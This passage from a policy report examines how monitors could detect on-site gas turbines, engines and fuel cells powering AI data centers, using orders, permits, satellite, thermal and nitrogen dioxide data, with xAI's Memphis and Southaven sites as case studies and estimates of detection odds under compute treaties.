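| High-speed gas engines | Rows of identical long boxes, with thin exhaust stacks and usually round radiator fans | Diesel backup generators or chillers |
| Medium-speed engines | A long hall with stacks and banks of radiators outside | A factory |
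| Gas turbines, on trailers or fixed | Larger units facing the same way, with round stacks and square air filters | Any small power plant |
| Fuel cells | Low cabinets packed side by side on concrete pads, without tall stacks | Batteries or electrical equipment |
| Batteries | Narrow, identical containers in tight rows, with transformers nearby | Fuel cells or shipping containers |

Turbines are the easiest to recognize. Engines are harder because data centers also keep rows of diesel generators. The study describes these generators as thin, pale rectangles without fans, so radiator fans on similar boxes may suggest engines that run for long periods. Fans are not conclusive, though, because some diesel generators have visible radiators and air-cooled chillers are also boxes with many small fans. Fuel cells will probably be the hardest to recognize, since nobody has yet built a bank of several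 hundred megawatts for analysts to learn from.

Medium-speed engines normally stand inside a hall, where the roof hides them, so an analyst has to count the stacks and radiators outside. Counting stacks works if each engine has its own, but several exhaust pipes may share one.

In satellite images from May 2026, Thomas found 18 of the 32 Jenbacher engines planned for the first phase of EdgeConneX's campus in New Albany, Ohio. The 32 engines are to supply about 120 MW, so the 18 represent nearly 70 MW. Unlike a permit or an announcement, the images showed how far the installation had progressed, but they did not show whether any engine was connected to gas or running.

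At Socrates South, Thomas saw storage containers beside the generators, although he had found no permit that mentioned batteries. At Stargate Frontier, he saw five data center buildings under construction, but none of the 620 engines in the permit was visible yet. A monitor who had the permit but no images might have assumed that power would be available much sooner.

Identifying a turbine's model matters as much as counting units. xAI's sites around Memphis use both the 16.5 MW Solar Titan 130 and the 35 MW GE Vernova TM2500. If an analyst counted 59 turbines but couldn't tell the two models apart, total capacity could be between about 970 MW and 2,070 MW.

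Batteries cause a similar problem, because a container's power rating isn't visible from above. Cleanview's case study *Colossus 1 & 2* counts 119 Tesla Megapacks at Colossus 1 in May 2026 and puts them at roughly 120 MW, or about 1 MW each. It also lists 168 Megapacks with 324 MW there a year earlier, or almost 2 MW each. xAI may have moved some containers in between, but the difference in power per container probably comes from the assumed rating.

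### Images against announcements

Developers sometimes exaggerate their progress, and satellite images are a good way to check their claims. The Federation of American Scientists followed a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024 that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image from the previous day, with 10 m pixels, showed disturbed earth and the outline of the site, so the claim was true.

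In April 2025 Khazna said the steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier showed that builders hadn't finished laying the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it also moved its completion date from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, and the new date is for an initial phase.

Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* similarly checks Project Matador in Texas. The developer's website described the project as under construction, but satellite images had shown no noticeable activity for months. Such checks help a monitor decide which large permits and orders to leave for later.

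### Thirty-five turbines in Memphis

The best-known case is xAI's first Memphis data center, where the company began installing gas turbines shortly after the project was announced on June 5, 2024. Residents noticed the turbines and told the Southern Environmental Law Center, a group of environmental lawyers. On August 1 the law center asked the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department found none, according to the law center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*. In January 2025 xAI applied for permission to run 15 turbines.

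On April 9, 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center released photographs of xAI's datacenter from a flight it had arranged with SouthWings, a group of volunteer pilots. The photographs showed 35 turbines, far more than were previously known, according to the center's *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number*.

Days later, Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. Idle and running turbines look much the same in ordinary photographs, so the center arranged another flight with a thermal camera. The thermal images, dated April 24, showed more than 30 turbines running.

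County officials maintained that the turbines legally needed no permit, as Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports, but their reply didn't address the count. In June the center gave notice that the NAACP intended to sue, and xAI then removed the turbines for which it wasn't seeking permits. The county approved the other 15 on July 2.

Satellite images have since confirmed the reduction. The Federation of American Scientists counted 12 turbines in an image from October 19, 2025, and Cleanview counted 12 again in May 2026. The federation's study dates xAI's permission for 15 turbines to 2024, but the law center's timeline is more convincing on this point because the county had no permit on file in August 2024 and xAI didn't apply until January 2025.

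The flights needed no sophisticated equipment, but they needed access to the airspace. Wasil and colleagues list remote sensing among the methods a country can use without the suspected country's consent, which is true of satellites. But a foreign monitor couldn't fly a small plane or a drone over a data center without permission, so an agreement that relied on pictures like those from Memphis would have to allow the flights.

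### Sixty-nine at Southaven

xAI's power plant at Southaven has had many more counts. The machines kept arriving, so most of the counts were soon out of date.

| Date | Turbines on site | Basis of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | Cleanview's timeline |
| Late January 2026 | 27, of which 15 were running | Floodlight's drone images |
| Mid-April 2026 | 33 | The plaintiffs' belief when they sued |
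| Early May 2026 | 46 | Emails to the state regulator |
| May 13, 2026 | 59 | Cleanview's count from a satellite image |
| July 2026 | 69 | The state regulator's count |

Floodlight flew a thermal drone over the site in late January and had several experts analyze the images, which showed 15 of the 27 turbines running. At about 18 MW each, those 15 could have produced some 275 MW, compared with 495 MW for all 27. But a thermal image shows only one moment, and public records that Floodlight obtained showed that xAI had used 18 of the turbines since at least November. A monitor would need repeated flights to learn how much of the plant normally ran, and still couldn't tell from a hot stack whether its turbine was at half or full load.

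Mississippi's environmental regulator told Floodlight that its permit exemption still applied. xAI didn't respond.

The plaintiffs' count of 33 turbines in April was probably already too low. *Musk's xAI Adds 19 New Gas Turbines Despite Ongoing Lawsuit* (Taft, 2026) reports on emails showing that xAI installed 19 turbines, totaling more than 500 MW, between late March and early May. An image from early March would have missed all of them.

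The satellite count was 13 higher than the total in those emails. More machines may have arrived within days, or the emails may have covered only turbines ready to run. A later press report gave 57 for June, so Cleanview may also have counted a few objects that weren't turbines. Cleanview's newsletter describes nearly 60 turbines across both xAI sites, but its case study lists 59 at Southaven and another 12 in Memphis.

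Even so, the count from the image was much closer to the truth than the company's figure. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that the regulator's 69 was more than double the number xAI had previously acknowledged. xAI now uses the figure of 69 in its own statement about removing the units.

### How much heat there is to see

Wasil and colleagues consider infrared imaging particularly promising for finding hidden data centers, because computing hardware gives off heat that is difficult to mask. On-site generators add to that heat. The heat rates in the previous section give the amount, since any fuel energy that doesn't become electricity leaves the machine as heat:

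> waste heat per MW of electricity = (heat rate − 3,412) ÷ 3,412

| Source of heat | Heat per MW of electricity | Heat at a 156 MW site |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel cells | 0.9 MW | About 140 MW |
| Gas engines | 1.4 MW | About 220 MW |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 1.7 MW | About 260 MW |
| Computers and cooling, with any power source | 1.0 MW | 156 MW |

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, so the last row applies whether the site runs on fuel cells, solar panels or the grid. With the heat from on-site generation included, a turbine-powered site releases about 2.7 MW of heat for each megawatt it uses, and a fuel-cell site about 1.9 MW. Fuel cells release less heat than turbines, but the total falls by less than a third.

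The amount of heat a site gives off is a poor guide to how bright it looks from orbit. Thermal satellites observe mainly at wavelengths that pass easily through air, and hot exhaust gas is nearly transparent at those wavelengths too, so the satellites detect hot metal and warm surfaces instead. A turbine sends most of its waste heat out in exhaust at around 500°C, which makes the stack very hot. An engine loses much of its heat through radiators, which are far cooler, and a data center's cooling equipment may be only 10 or 20 degrees warmer than the air.

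Sunlight also interferes. At noon it delivers about 1,000 watts per square meter, so the 156 MW from the computers equals the sunlight falling on just 16 hectares. Images taken on a cool, clear night are therefore more useful.

Resolution determines whether a monitor can count units. The thermal sensors on the US Landsat satellites have pixels 100 m across. A stack opening 2 m wide at 400°C would raise the temperature reading of such a pixel by about 0.3°C, much less than the usual difference between asphalt and grass. Several stacks close together might raise it by a degree or so, which an analyst could notice at a known site but couldn't use to count the stacks.

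HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, offers thermal images with pixels as small as 3.5 m. The same stack would fill about a quarter of one pixel and stand out clearly if the satellite looked down into it. This could make the Memphis count possible from orbit. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures at that resolution, but it lists thermal imaging of working data centers as a topic for future research.

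### Cooling equipment gives the computers away

A large data center needs chillers or cooling towers to remove heat, and these are often visible in ordinary images. The research organization Epoch AI counts them and estimates how much power the computers inside can use. In August 2026, it estimated that Colossus 2, which the Southaven turbines supply, had 946 MW of computing, equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. The estimate also draws on drone images and company disclosures.

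Cleanview's 59 turbines had about 1.3 GW of capacity, or 1.37 times the computing power, which is close to the ratio of 1.44 in the worked example. The dates differ by about three months, so the two ratios are less comparable than they appear.

Cooling equipment alone gives only a rough estimate of a site's power capacity. Epoch AI's method gave a range of roughly 200 to 500 MW for Colossus 1, which has a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fan speeds aren't visible, some of Amazon's data centers have no clear cooling signature, and water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. Wasil and colleagues add that a developer could build underground or release the heat into a large body of water.

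A monitor checking a site with fuel cells should still look for cooling equipment first. Five hundred fuel cell cabinets may be mistaken for batteries, but the computers need about as much cooling as they would with any other power supply.

### Can satellites see the pollution?

Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, absorbs certain colors of sunlight, so a satellite can measure how much of it lies between the ground and space. NASA's TEMPO instrument scans North America every daylight hour, and the European instrument TROPOMI covers most of the world once a day. Their pixels are several kilometers across, so they can't separate one turbine from another.

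Satellite measurements of nitrogen dioxide gave an ambiguous signal at the first Memphis site. *Inside Memphis' Battle Against Elon Musk's xAI Data Center* (Chow, 2025) describes an analysis of public satellite data that University of Tennessee researchers did for TIME. Average nitrogen dioxide was 3% higher after June 2024 than before, while the peaks immediately around the data center rose by 79%. In an industrial part of a city, a 3% rise in the average would be unlikely to prompt a search for turbines.

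Southaven stood out clearly in satellite data. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) compared pollution near the site with earlier years. In TROPOMI's data, the excess close to the site rose in 2026 by almost four times its highest level between 2019 and 2025, while the median change at 655 other locations was close to zero. The researchers also searched TEMPO's data for the contiguous United States without using any known source locations. Over two months, Southaven ranked first among 227,072 grid cells.

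This is the strongest published evidence that a satellite could find an unreported modular power plant. The cells must have averaged no more than about 6 km across, so the result would have given inspectors a small area to visit. But the researchers already knew about the plant, and neighbors had been complaining about it since the previous November.

Southaven's turbines emit more nitrogen oxides than any other facility in Tennessee, Mississippi or Arkansas, according to WPLN's *This data center rivals TVA's largest coal plant for climate pollution*. Many of them lack selective catalytic reduction, the standard exhaust treatment that turns most nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured the site's emissions by rotating each TEMPO scan to line up the wind, then averaging the scans over two-week periods. It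 concludes that satellites can quantify emissions from AI data centers whose turbines lack selective catalytic reduction.

A cleaner plant would be much harder to see. The next table converts the emission rates from the section on permits into kilograms per hour. The Southaven figures are the plaintiffs' estimates of what the turbines could emit.

| Plant | Nitrogen oxides (kg per hour) |
|---|---|
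| Southaven, larger fleet | About 520 |
| Southaven, first 27 turbines | About 175 |
| 156 MW site, turbines at Southaven's rate | 55 |
| 156 MW site, gas plant with good exhaust treatment | 16 |
| Project Jupiter, 2.45 GW of fuel cells at SpaceX's rate | 3.4 |
| 156 MW site, fuel cells at SpaceX's rate | 0.2 |

Earlier work suggested that TROPOMI could usually pick out a single source emitting about 400 kg an hour, or about 100 kg an hour in ideal conditions. Southaven fits that pattern because its increase was nearly five times the second largest in the national comparison of 656 locations. A plant emitting about 100 kg an hour would therefore have been hard to separate from ordinary changes elsewhere.

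The worked example with good exhaust treatment falls far below that. It would emit less than the Tennessee Valley Authority's gas plant near the Southaven turbines, which averaged 21 kg an hour, an amount the researchers treated as minor. Plants that stay under the 250-ton permit threshold receive the lightest review, and they are also the least likely to be detected from space because they emit at most 26 kg an hour on average.

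Fuel cells have no flame, so they form very little nitrogen oxide, and these instruments would probably not detect even Project Jupiter. Thomas gives a reduction of about 92% compared with turbines, which is smaller than SpaceX's figures imply. Applying that reduction to Southaven's emission rate would put Project Jupiter at around 70 kg an hour, still below the detection limit for ideal conditions. Fuel cells do emit carbon dioxide, but the air already contains so much of it that satellites have measured plumes mainly from very large coal plants.

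Longer averaging may reveal weaker sources. *Hourly Nitrogen Oxides Emissions Estimated From TEMPO*, by Sun, Saju and colleagues, compares hourly satellite estimates with monitor readings at individual facilities, which should help establish how small a source TEMPO can measure. TEMPO covers only North America. Other instruments take hourly measurements over East Asia and Europe, but monitoring the Gulf states would depend mainly on TROPOMI's daily pass.

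### Searching without an address

Noise has so far been a better way to find these units than satellite imagery. Noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign of the Southaven turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center. Neighbors' complaints also exposed the unapproved bitcoin generators in Alberta. Both sites were visible from above the whole time, but nobody had a reason to look for them.

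Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists. At that price, one set covering the contiguous United States, which has about 7.7 million square kilometers of land, would cost around $115 million before any discount. Turbines can arrive within weeks, so a monitor would need several sets a year. Free images cover the same ground every few days in clear weather, but with 10 m pixels they show little more than cleared land and large buildings.

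Software would have to do most of the searching, and a program that wrongly flagged one square kilometer in 10,000 would produce about 770 false alarms across that area. Oilfields, factories and ordinary data centers could trigger them because they also have rows of containers with stacks. The federation considers automated detection mostly conceptual at present and doubts that analysts can find even very large data centers without knowing where to look.

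A search for new buildings could also miss important sites. Cleanview notes that Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, another xAI data center was once a warehouse, and the Southaven turbines stand on an old power plant site. In each place, the sign to look for was new equipment around an existing building.

Clouds block ordinary and thermal images and spoil nitrogen dioxide readings. Commercial satellites pass often enough to get a clear picture eventually, but a rainy region may stay hidden for weeks. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and at night. They could at least show that large metal objects had appeared, though the federation leaves their value for tracking data centers to future research.

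Small clusters are the hardest to find with any of these methods. The seven engines for a 29 MW plant, each about the size of a 40-foot shipping container, would cover less ground than a tennis court, not counting the gaps between them. With good exhaust treatment, the plant would emit 2 or 3 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour.

A list of addresses makes the cost of imagery manageable. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so checking 500 suspected sites once at $1,000 per site would cost $500,000.

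## Judging whether a monitoring scheme covers modular power

Orders, permits, fuel records and images each miss some clusters and flag some sites unrelated to AI. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a monitoring scheme needs to know how those errors combine. An assessor can start by choosing the smallest cluster size that matters and calculating how much of such a cluster's power equipment the scheme would cover, then estimate how many clusters the scheme would miss and how many false alarms it would raise. The assessor should then ask who could correct each error, since errors matter less when someone would notice them and could correct them with a phone call.

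### The smallest cluster that matters

The minimum size depends on the agreement. Baker and colleagues design their verification methods for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than many near-frontier models needed in 2025, and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100s.

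The table uses their figures to show how quickly a cluster could reach the banned amount. The last column applies the overhead and reserve used earlier for the 187 MW plant.

| Cluster size | Time to reach 10^24 operations | On-site generation needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | Under 3 hours | 187 MW |
| 10,000 H100s | 28 hours | 19 MW |
| 1,000 H100s | 12 days | 1.9 MW |
| 100 H100s | 117 days | 0.2 MW |

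A thousand H100s powered by one 2 MW Caterpillar engine could break the limit in under two weeks, and newer chips would need about a seventh of that power. No scheme that tracks generators could pick out such a purchase, so under this treaty power monitoring can only help find the largest violations. Other methods have to find the rest.

A monitor can also find a cluster too late. If 100,000 H100s can break the limit in an afternoon, a satellite image from the following day won't prevent the violation. Orders and permits are more useful here because they usually exist before the chips start running. A looser agreement with a limit of 10^26 operations would allow more time, since the same cluster would need about 12 days to reach it.

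Distributed training can lower the minimum further. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a government determined to cheat could easily afford to pay, say, 30% more to split a run across 20 sites. Each site with 5,000 H100s would need about 9.4 MW of generation, or three Jenbacher engines. They describe a favorable future in which a monitor would have to watch only the world's 50 largest data centers, but they expect it will have to watch many more.

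Splitting a run across 20 sites also gives the monitor 20 chances to find one. If it had a 5% chance of finding each site, it would have a 64% chance of finding at least one. At 1% per site, the chance would be 18%. Both figures assume the chances are independent, which is optimistic because the same people would plan all 20 sites, so whatever hid one would tend to hide the others. But investigators who found one site could look for the rest through its staff and suppliers.

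### Thresholds for machines, buyers and sites

A monitor can't follow every generator, so its rules need a minimum size for reporting. That threshold can apply to a single machine, a buyer's total purchases or all the equipment on a site, and each choice leaves different gaps.

If manufacturers had to report every machine above 30 MW, they would report the six trailer-mounted turbines that could power 100,000 H100s, but not the 45 Jenbacher engines that could power the same number. They also wouldn't report the generators at Meta's El Paso plant, which total 366 MW but are each no larger than half a megawatt. A threshold of 0.4 MW would include all of these machines, but also generators for hospitals, farms and supermarkets.

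A threshold per buyer avoids this problem. If manufacturers had to report any customer who bought more than 50 MW in a year, the 187 MW plant would show up in their reports whatever machines it used, provided that one company bought them all. Four companies buying a quarter each would stay below the threshold. They might not be hiding anything, since a landlord, a power-service company and a tenant can each buy part of a plant, and many campuses grow in phases. The monitor would have to add up purchases by companies with the same owner over two or three years. Even then, the monitor may learn little about any one cluster from a buyer's total. VoltaGrid would exceed the threshold with every large order, and the monitor still wouldn't know where the engines were going.

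A threshold per site, such as 20 MW of generation at one location, comes closest to what the monitor wants to know, but it is the hardest to apply because no single seller may know the total. At a mixed plant like Socrates South, someone would have to combine reports from several manufacturers. Every seller would need to identify the site the same way, preferably by coordinates, because project and company names vary. Serial numbers would prevent double counting when an engine maker and the company that packages its engines both report the same machine. Owners would also have to report when they moved a machine.

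The rule also needs to define a site. The Southaven turbines are in Mississippi and supply chips in Tennessee, and SpaceX says its two neighboring plants in Texas are separate. The simplest definition would count all the generators that can supply the same data center as one site. A 20 MW threshold would still miss every part of a training run split across 20 sites, unless the monitor also added up each operator's sites.

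Banks have dealt with a similar problem for decades. US banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000. If a bank knows that several deposits on one day are for the same person, it has to add them together. Splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime even if the money is legal. Banks also have to report suspicious patterns below the threshold. Scher and Thiergart note that earlier research on AI rules adapted the term and called the equivalent evasion "structured training".

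A bank can add up a customer's deposits at its own branches but can't see deposits at other banks. Only the government agency that receives every bank's reports can total them all, and generator manufacturers would similarly depend on a central registry to total a customer's purchases from different manufacturers. US banks file around 20 million cash reports a year, nearly all about lawful business. These reports are more useful for looking up someone investigators already suspect than for discovering an unknown criminal. A generator registry would probably also be most useful for checking a site that a neighbor's complaint or a satellite image had already flagged.

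Generators should be easier to track than cash because they have serial numbers, stay in one place for months or years, and come from far fewer companies than there are banks. But their threshold would need updating more often. Inflation has made the $10,000 cash threshold, which dates from the early 1970s, cover transactions of less and less real value, whereas a fixed threshold in megawatts would let more computing go unreported as chips improve.

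### Three schemes for two clusters

Nobody has measured how often any of these schemes would find a hidden cluster, so the detection probabilities below are assumptions chosen to show how the calculation works. The coverage figures come from the earlier calculation based on Thomas's count.

For a scheme that relies on manufacturers' reports, the calculation is:

> chance of finding a cluster = coverage × chance that the monitor recognizes the order and traces it to the site

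If GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi report all their orders, they cover about 32% of identified capacity, or 18% without the 4.5 GW plant at Homer City. The 32% figure is more relevant to the 1 GW cluster and the 18% figure to the cluster with 130 MW of computing, since a plant as large as Homer City is poor evidence of how someone would power the smaller cluster. Adding Caterpillar, Bloom, INNIO and ProEnergy raises coverage to 94%, or 93% without Homer City.

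This example assumes that the monitor recognizes and traces 60% of the reported orders for the smaller cluster's 187 MW plant and 90% of those for the larger cluster's 1,440 MW plant. The second rate is higher because an order that size stands out at any manufacturer. Reports from the three turbine manufacturers would then give the monitor an 11% chance of finding the smaller cluster and a 29% chance of finding the larger one. Reports from all seven manufacturers would raise those chances to 56% and 85%. If the turbine manufacturers reported only their heavy-duty machines, the chances would be close to zero for the smaller cluster and about 15% for the larger.

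The most ambitious scheme adds permits, fuel records and images. The table gives an assumed chance that each source alone would reveal the cluster.

| Signal | 130 MW of computing | 1 GW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from seven manufacturers | 56% | 85% |
| Air permits | 50% | 80% |
| Fuel records | 40% | 80% |
| Images, without a known address | 10% | 40% |

The larger cluster has a higher chance of detection throughout because it takes up more land and is more likely to need a major permit and a new pipeline.

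Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, explain how to combine such checks. If a violator has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 20% × 5%, or 1%. With more signals, the formula becomes:

> chance of finding a cluster = 1 − (chance that signal A misses it × chance that signal B misses it × …)

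The four chances of missing the smaller cluster are 44%, 50%, 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives a 12% chance of missing it entirely, so the scheme would find it 88% of the time. It would find the larger cluster 99.6% of the time.

Harack and colleagues add the condition that the checks must be independent, and these four aren't, because one decision can remove several signals at once. For example, a developer who rents old trailer-mounted turbines may not need to place a new order or, in a state like Mississippi, get an air permit. Someone who takes care to avoid one kind of record will probably think about the others too.

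The next table shows how much this matters for the smaller cluster. It assumes that half the operators make no effort to hide and half are careful. Each signal has the same average success rate as before.

| Signal | Operators who don't hide | Careful operators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | 92% | 20% | 56% |
| Permits | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Fuel records | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Images | 20% | 0% | 10% |
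| At least one signal | 99.8% | 35% | 68% |

The monitor now misses 32% of clusters instead of 12%, although no signal has become worse on average. The extra signals mostly detect the same easy-to-find clusters as the others. The monitor finds only about one in three clusters run by careful operators, who are the main reason for having a monitoring scheme.

This effect matters less for the larger cluster. Suppose the monitor has a 70% chance of finding a careful operator's cluster of this size through orders, 60% through permits, 60% through fuel records, and 20% through images. It would still find 96% of careful operators' clusters, and about 98% of all clusters this size.

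| Scheme | 130 MW of computing | 1 GW of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Three heavy-duty manufacturers, reporting all their turbines | 11% | 29% |
| Seven major manufacturers | 56% | 85% |
| Seven manufacturers, permits, fuel and images, if independent | 88% | 99.6% |
| The same, if half the operators are careful | 68% | 98% |

The ranking of the schemes is more reliable than the percentages. For either cluster, the monitor gains more by adding reports from the other four manufacturers than by adding permits, fuel records and images to the first seven manufacturers' reports. The ranking would change if careful buyers could easily find a manufacturer that doesn't report, as they probably could for the smaller cluster.

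A monitor could replace some of these assumptions with measurements by giving analysts a year of orders, permits and pipeline filings, withholding the names of known data centers, and counting how many of them the analysts found. The satellite search that ranked Southaven first in the United States tested one signal this way, though on an unusually dirty plant. Measuring how often analysts would find careful operators would take a harder test, in which a cooperating company tried to equip a site without the analysts noticing.

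### When most alarms are false

Even a good scheme produces mostly false alarms if undeclared clusters are rare. The share of alarms that are real is:

> real alarms ÷ all alarms = (hidden clusters × chance of finding each) ÷ (hidden clusters × chance of finding each + ordinary sites × chance of wrongly flagging each)

Suppose a country has 10 hidden clusters of the smaller size and 1,000 ordinary sites with similar power equipment, and each of the four signals wrongly flags 5% of the ordinary sites. If the signals err independently, 18.5% of the ordinary sites will trigger at least one. A monitor that follows up every flag will investigate about 185 ordinary sites and find roughly seven of the 10 clusters, so about one alarm in 28 is real. If the country has only one hidden cluster, about one alarm in 275 is real.

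The monitor could cut the false alarms by flagging a site only when it triggers two signals. That would leave about 14 ordinary sites and five real clusters. But on the assumptions above, a careful operator's cluster has less than a 5% chance of triggering two signals, so nearly all of the five would belong to operators who weren't hiding.

Agreement between signals is also weaker evidence than the calculation suggests. A factory that installs 45 gas engines will have an equipment order, an air permit and a gas contract. All three correctly show that there is a power plant, but they may not show what the electricity is for. So more than 14 ordinary sites would pass a two-signal test.

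To rule these sites out, the monitor needs evidence of what the power is used for, such as large chillers, chip deliveries or the name of a tenant. High-resolution images cost around $1,000 each, so the monitor could check all of the roughly 190 flagged sites for about $190,000 and send inspectors only to those that still looked suspicious. False alarms are therefore affordable for clusters of this size, but they would be much harder to manage for a 29 MW plant. If 10,000 ordinary sites had similar equipment, the same error rates would produce 1,850 false alarms, and images of such small sites would settle fewer of them.

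The next table lists the people best placed to correct the main errors.

| Error | Who could correct it | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer didn't report the order | Dealers and customs officials | Sales and import records |
| The order has no known destination | The power-service company or equipment owner | The machines' current locations and the supply contract |
| The plant has no permit | Environmental inspectors, often after a complaint | Access to the site |
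| The permit or order belongs to an abandoned project | The developer or an image analyst | A recent image of the site |
| The flagged plant powers a factory | The factory's owner | A short visit by inspectors |
| The cluster triggered no signal | Someone outside the scheme, such as an employee or a chip tracker | A way to report it |

A scheme that depends on power equipment can't correct the last error by itself, so an assessor should check that the monitor can receive evidence from outside the scheme and keeps old reports. A tip about an unremarkable warehouse is more useful if someone can look up a report that a dealer delivered seven engines there two years earlier.

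### A state that makes its own engines

All these estimates assume that companies report and agencies share their records. A government hiding the cluster might make its own gas engines, own the gas company and publish no permits. It would then control the order reports, permits and fuel records, so monitors would have only images to work from.

The table applies the earlier probabilities to the remaining signals. It also includes a state that shares none of its own records but imports its engines from countries whose manufacturers report their sales.

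| Situation | Signals left | 130 MW of computing | 1 GW of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies report and agencies share records | All four | 88% | 99.6% |
| State imports engines and shares no records | Orders and images | 60% | 91% |
| State makes engines and shares no records | Images | 10% | 40% |

The Gulf states are closest to the middle row. China makes its own engines, so a secret government cluster there would be close to the bottom row. Building deeper underground or choosing cleaner equipment could also lower the remaining 10% and 40%.

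Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centers as a separate task from checking how known ones operate. They regard satellite images and public information as supplements to stronger methods, which for hidden sites are mainly whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies may be able to work without the state's permission, but interviews require access to people, and whistleblowers may need protection from their own government. Baker and colleagues consider it unclear how well any of the three works. Whistleblowing, for example, depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are.

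An on-site power plant increases the number of people who know about the cluster, because workers have to install and service the engines and supply the gas. If intelligence and whistleblowers had a 30% chance of revealing the smaller cluster and a 50% chance for the larger one, the totals in the bottom row would rise to 37% and 70%. The 30% and 50% figures are also assumptions, and whistleblowers might pose little risk to a government that ran the site with soldiers.

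An agreement could give inspectors the right to visit a suspicious site at short notice. Baker and colleagues point out that it could also treat a government's refusal to cooperate as a violation. But inspectors can only ask to visit a site they know about. Harack and colleagues explain that it is much harder to verify that something isn't happening, because the verifier may have to search everywhere it could be.

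They suggest checking a state's list of data centers against information about its electrical infrastructure, since a large unexplained load could expose an omission. However, they worry that states would resist sharing this information because a map of the power system has strategic value. An exchange could also reveal how much each side knows about the other. Scher and colleagues are more optimistic because they consider electricity data generally less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share. The disagreement may be partly about detail, since a regional consumption total reveals much less than the location of every substation. In either case, a plant that has never had a grid connection wouldn't appear in the data.

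### Should a monitor watch power at all?

A monitor with a limited budget might do better to spend it all on tracking chips. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over looking for secret data centers, for three reasons. Chips are closer to what an AI agreement regulates. They also come from a narrow supply chain with fewer than 20 fabrication plants, whereas many companies can build a gas engine. And data centers may be undetectable if an operator splits a training run among small sites.

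They think a government could probably arrange hundreds of megawatts for a distributed training run in secret, though it wouldn't be easy. They cite an estimate that about 500 data centers worldwide had more than 10 MW of capacity in 2023. A government could put AI chips into some of these without buying any generators, and a scheme that tracked generator orders wouldn't detect this.

Their other example is the US Navy's reactors. There are at least 100, and each produces tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. This is weaker evidence. It shows that a state can build power plants of the right size outside the civilian electricity industry, but most of these reactors are in submarines and aircraft carriers that need the power themselves.

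They also warn that inspecting every large data center would waste effort and cause political trouble. When they wrote in 2024, more than 80% of data center power went to work other than AI, and some sites ran classified government networks. AI's share has probably grown since, but a monitor that chose sites by their power use would still have to visit many with no AI chips.

Scher and colleagues give power a somewhat larger role than the other report, which Aaron Scher also helped write. Like that report, their draft treaty is built around locating chips, and electricity monitoring is one of 11 methods for doing this, along with sales records, inspections and whistleblowers. They consider electricity monitoring less useful for searching a government's own territory than for checking another country, presumably because a government can demand records and enter buildings at home.

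The best argument for their approach is that chip tracking starts late. They estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Records of new sales can't show where those chips are now, but the chips need electricity whenever they run. At 1.3 kW each, a million of them would draw 1.3 GW before cooling. The treaty would also have inspectors visit all aluminum smelters, which use comparable amounts of power, to check that none has become a data center.

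Defenders of chip tracking can answer that a government could spread smuggled chips among existing data centers, where a few extra megawatts would attract no attention. A record of every new chip also works equally well for a cluster of any size.

A more modest argument for monitoring power is that it can serve as an additional check, even though energy is far less concentrated than chips. Chip tracking and power monitoring fail for partly different reasons, since someone who has smuggled chips past customs still has to find a site, generators and fuel. If chip tracking found 80% of hidden clusters and power monitoring independently found 30%, using both would reduce the share missed from 20% to 14%. Whether that is worth the cost depends on what the same money would achieve if spent on better chip records.

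Power companies could also ask large customers, before a cluster is built, what they will compute and for whom. Hydro-Québec, the utility in the Canadian province of Quebec, already has a separate rate for cryptocurrency miners, so it has to know what kind of computing its customers do. Energy officials couldn't judge whether an AI model was dangerous, but they could pass the answers to an agency that could. However, a customer who doesn't like the questions can generate power on site. To close that gap, regulators would have to ask the same questions of anyone who installs a large private plant, and they would again face the problems of finding small generators.

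The value of power monitoring also depends on who makes the chips. If a state relies on foreign chips, a monitor may learn more from the manufacturers' records than from any search for engines. But Huawei already makes AI chips in China, and a government that controlled its own chip production could withhold its chip makers' records as well as records of engine sales. A foreign monitor would then have to rely on intelligence and on overhead images of a large cluster's power and cooling equipment.
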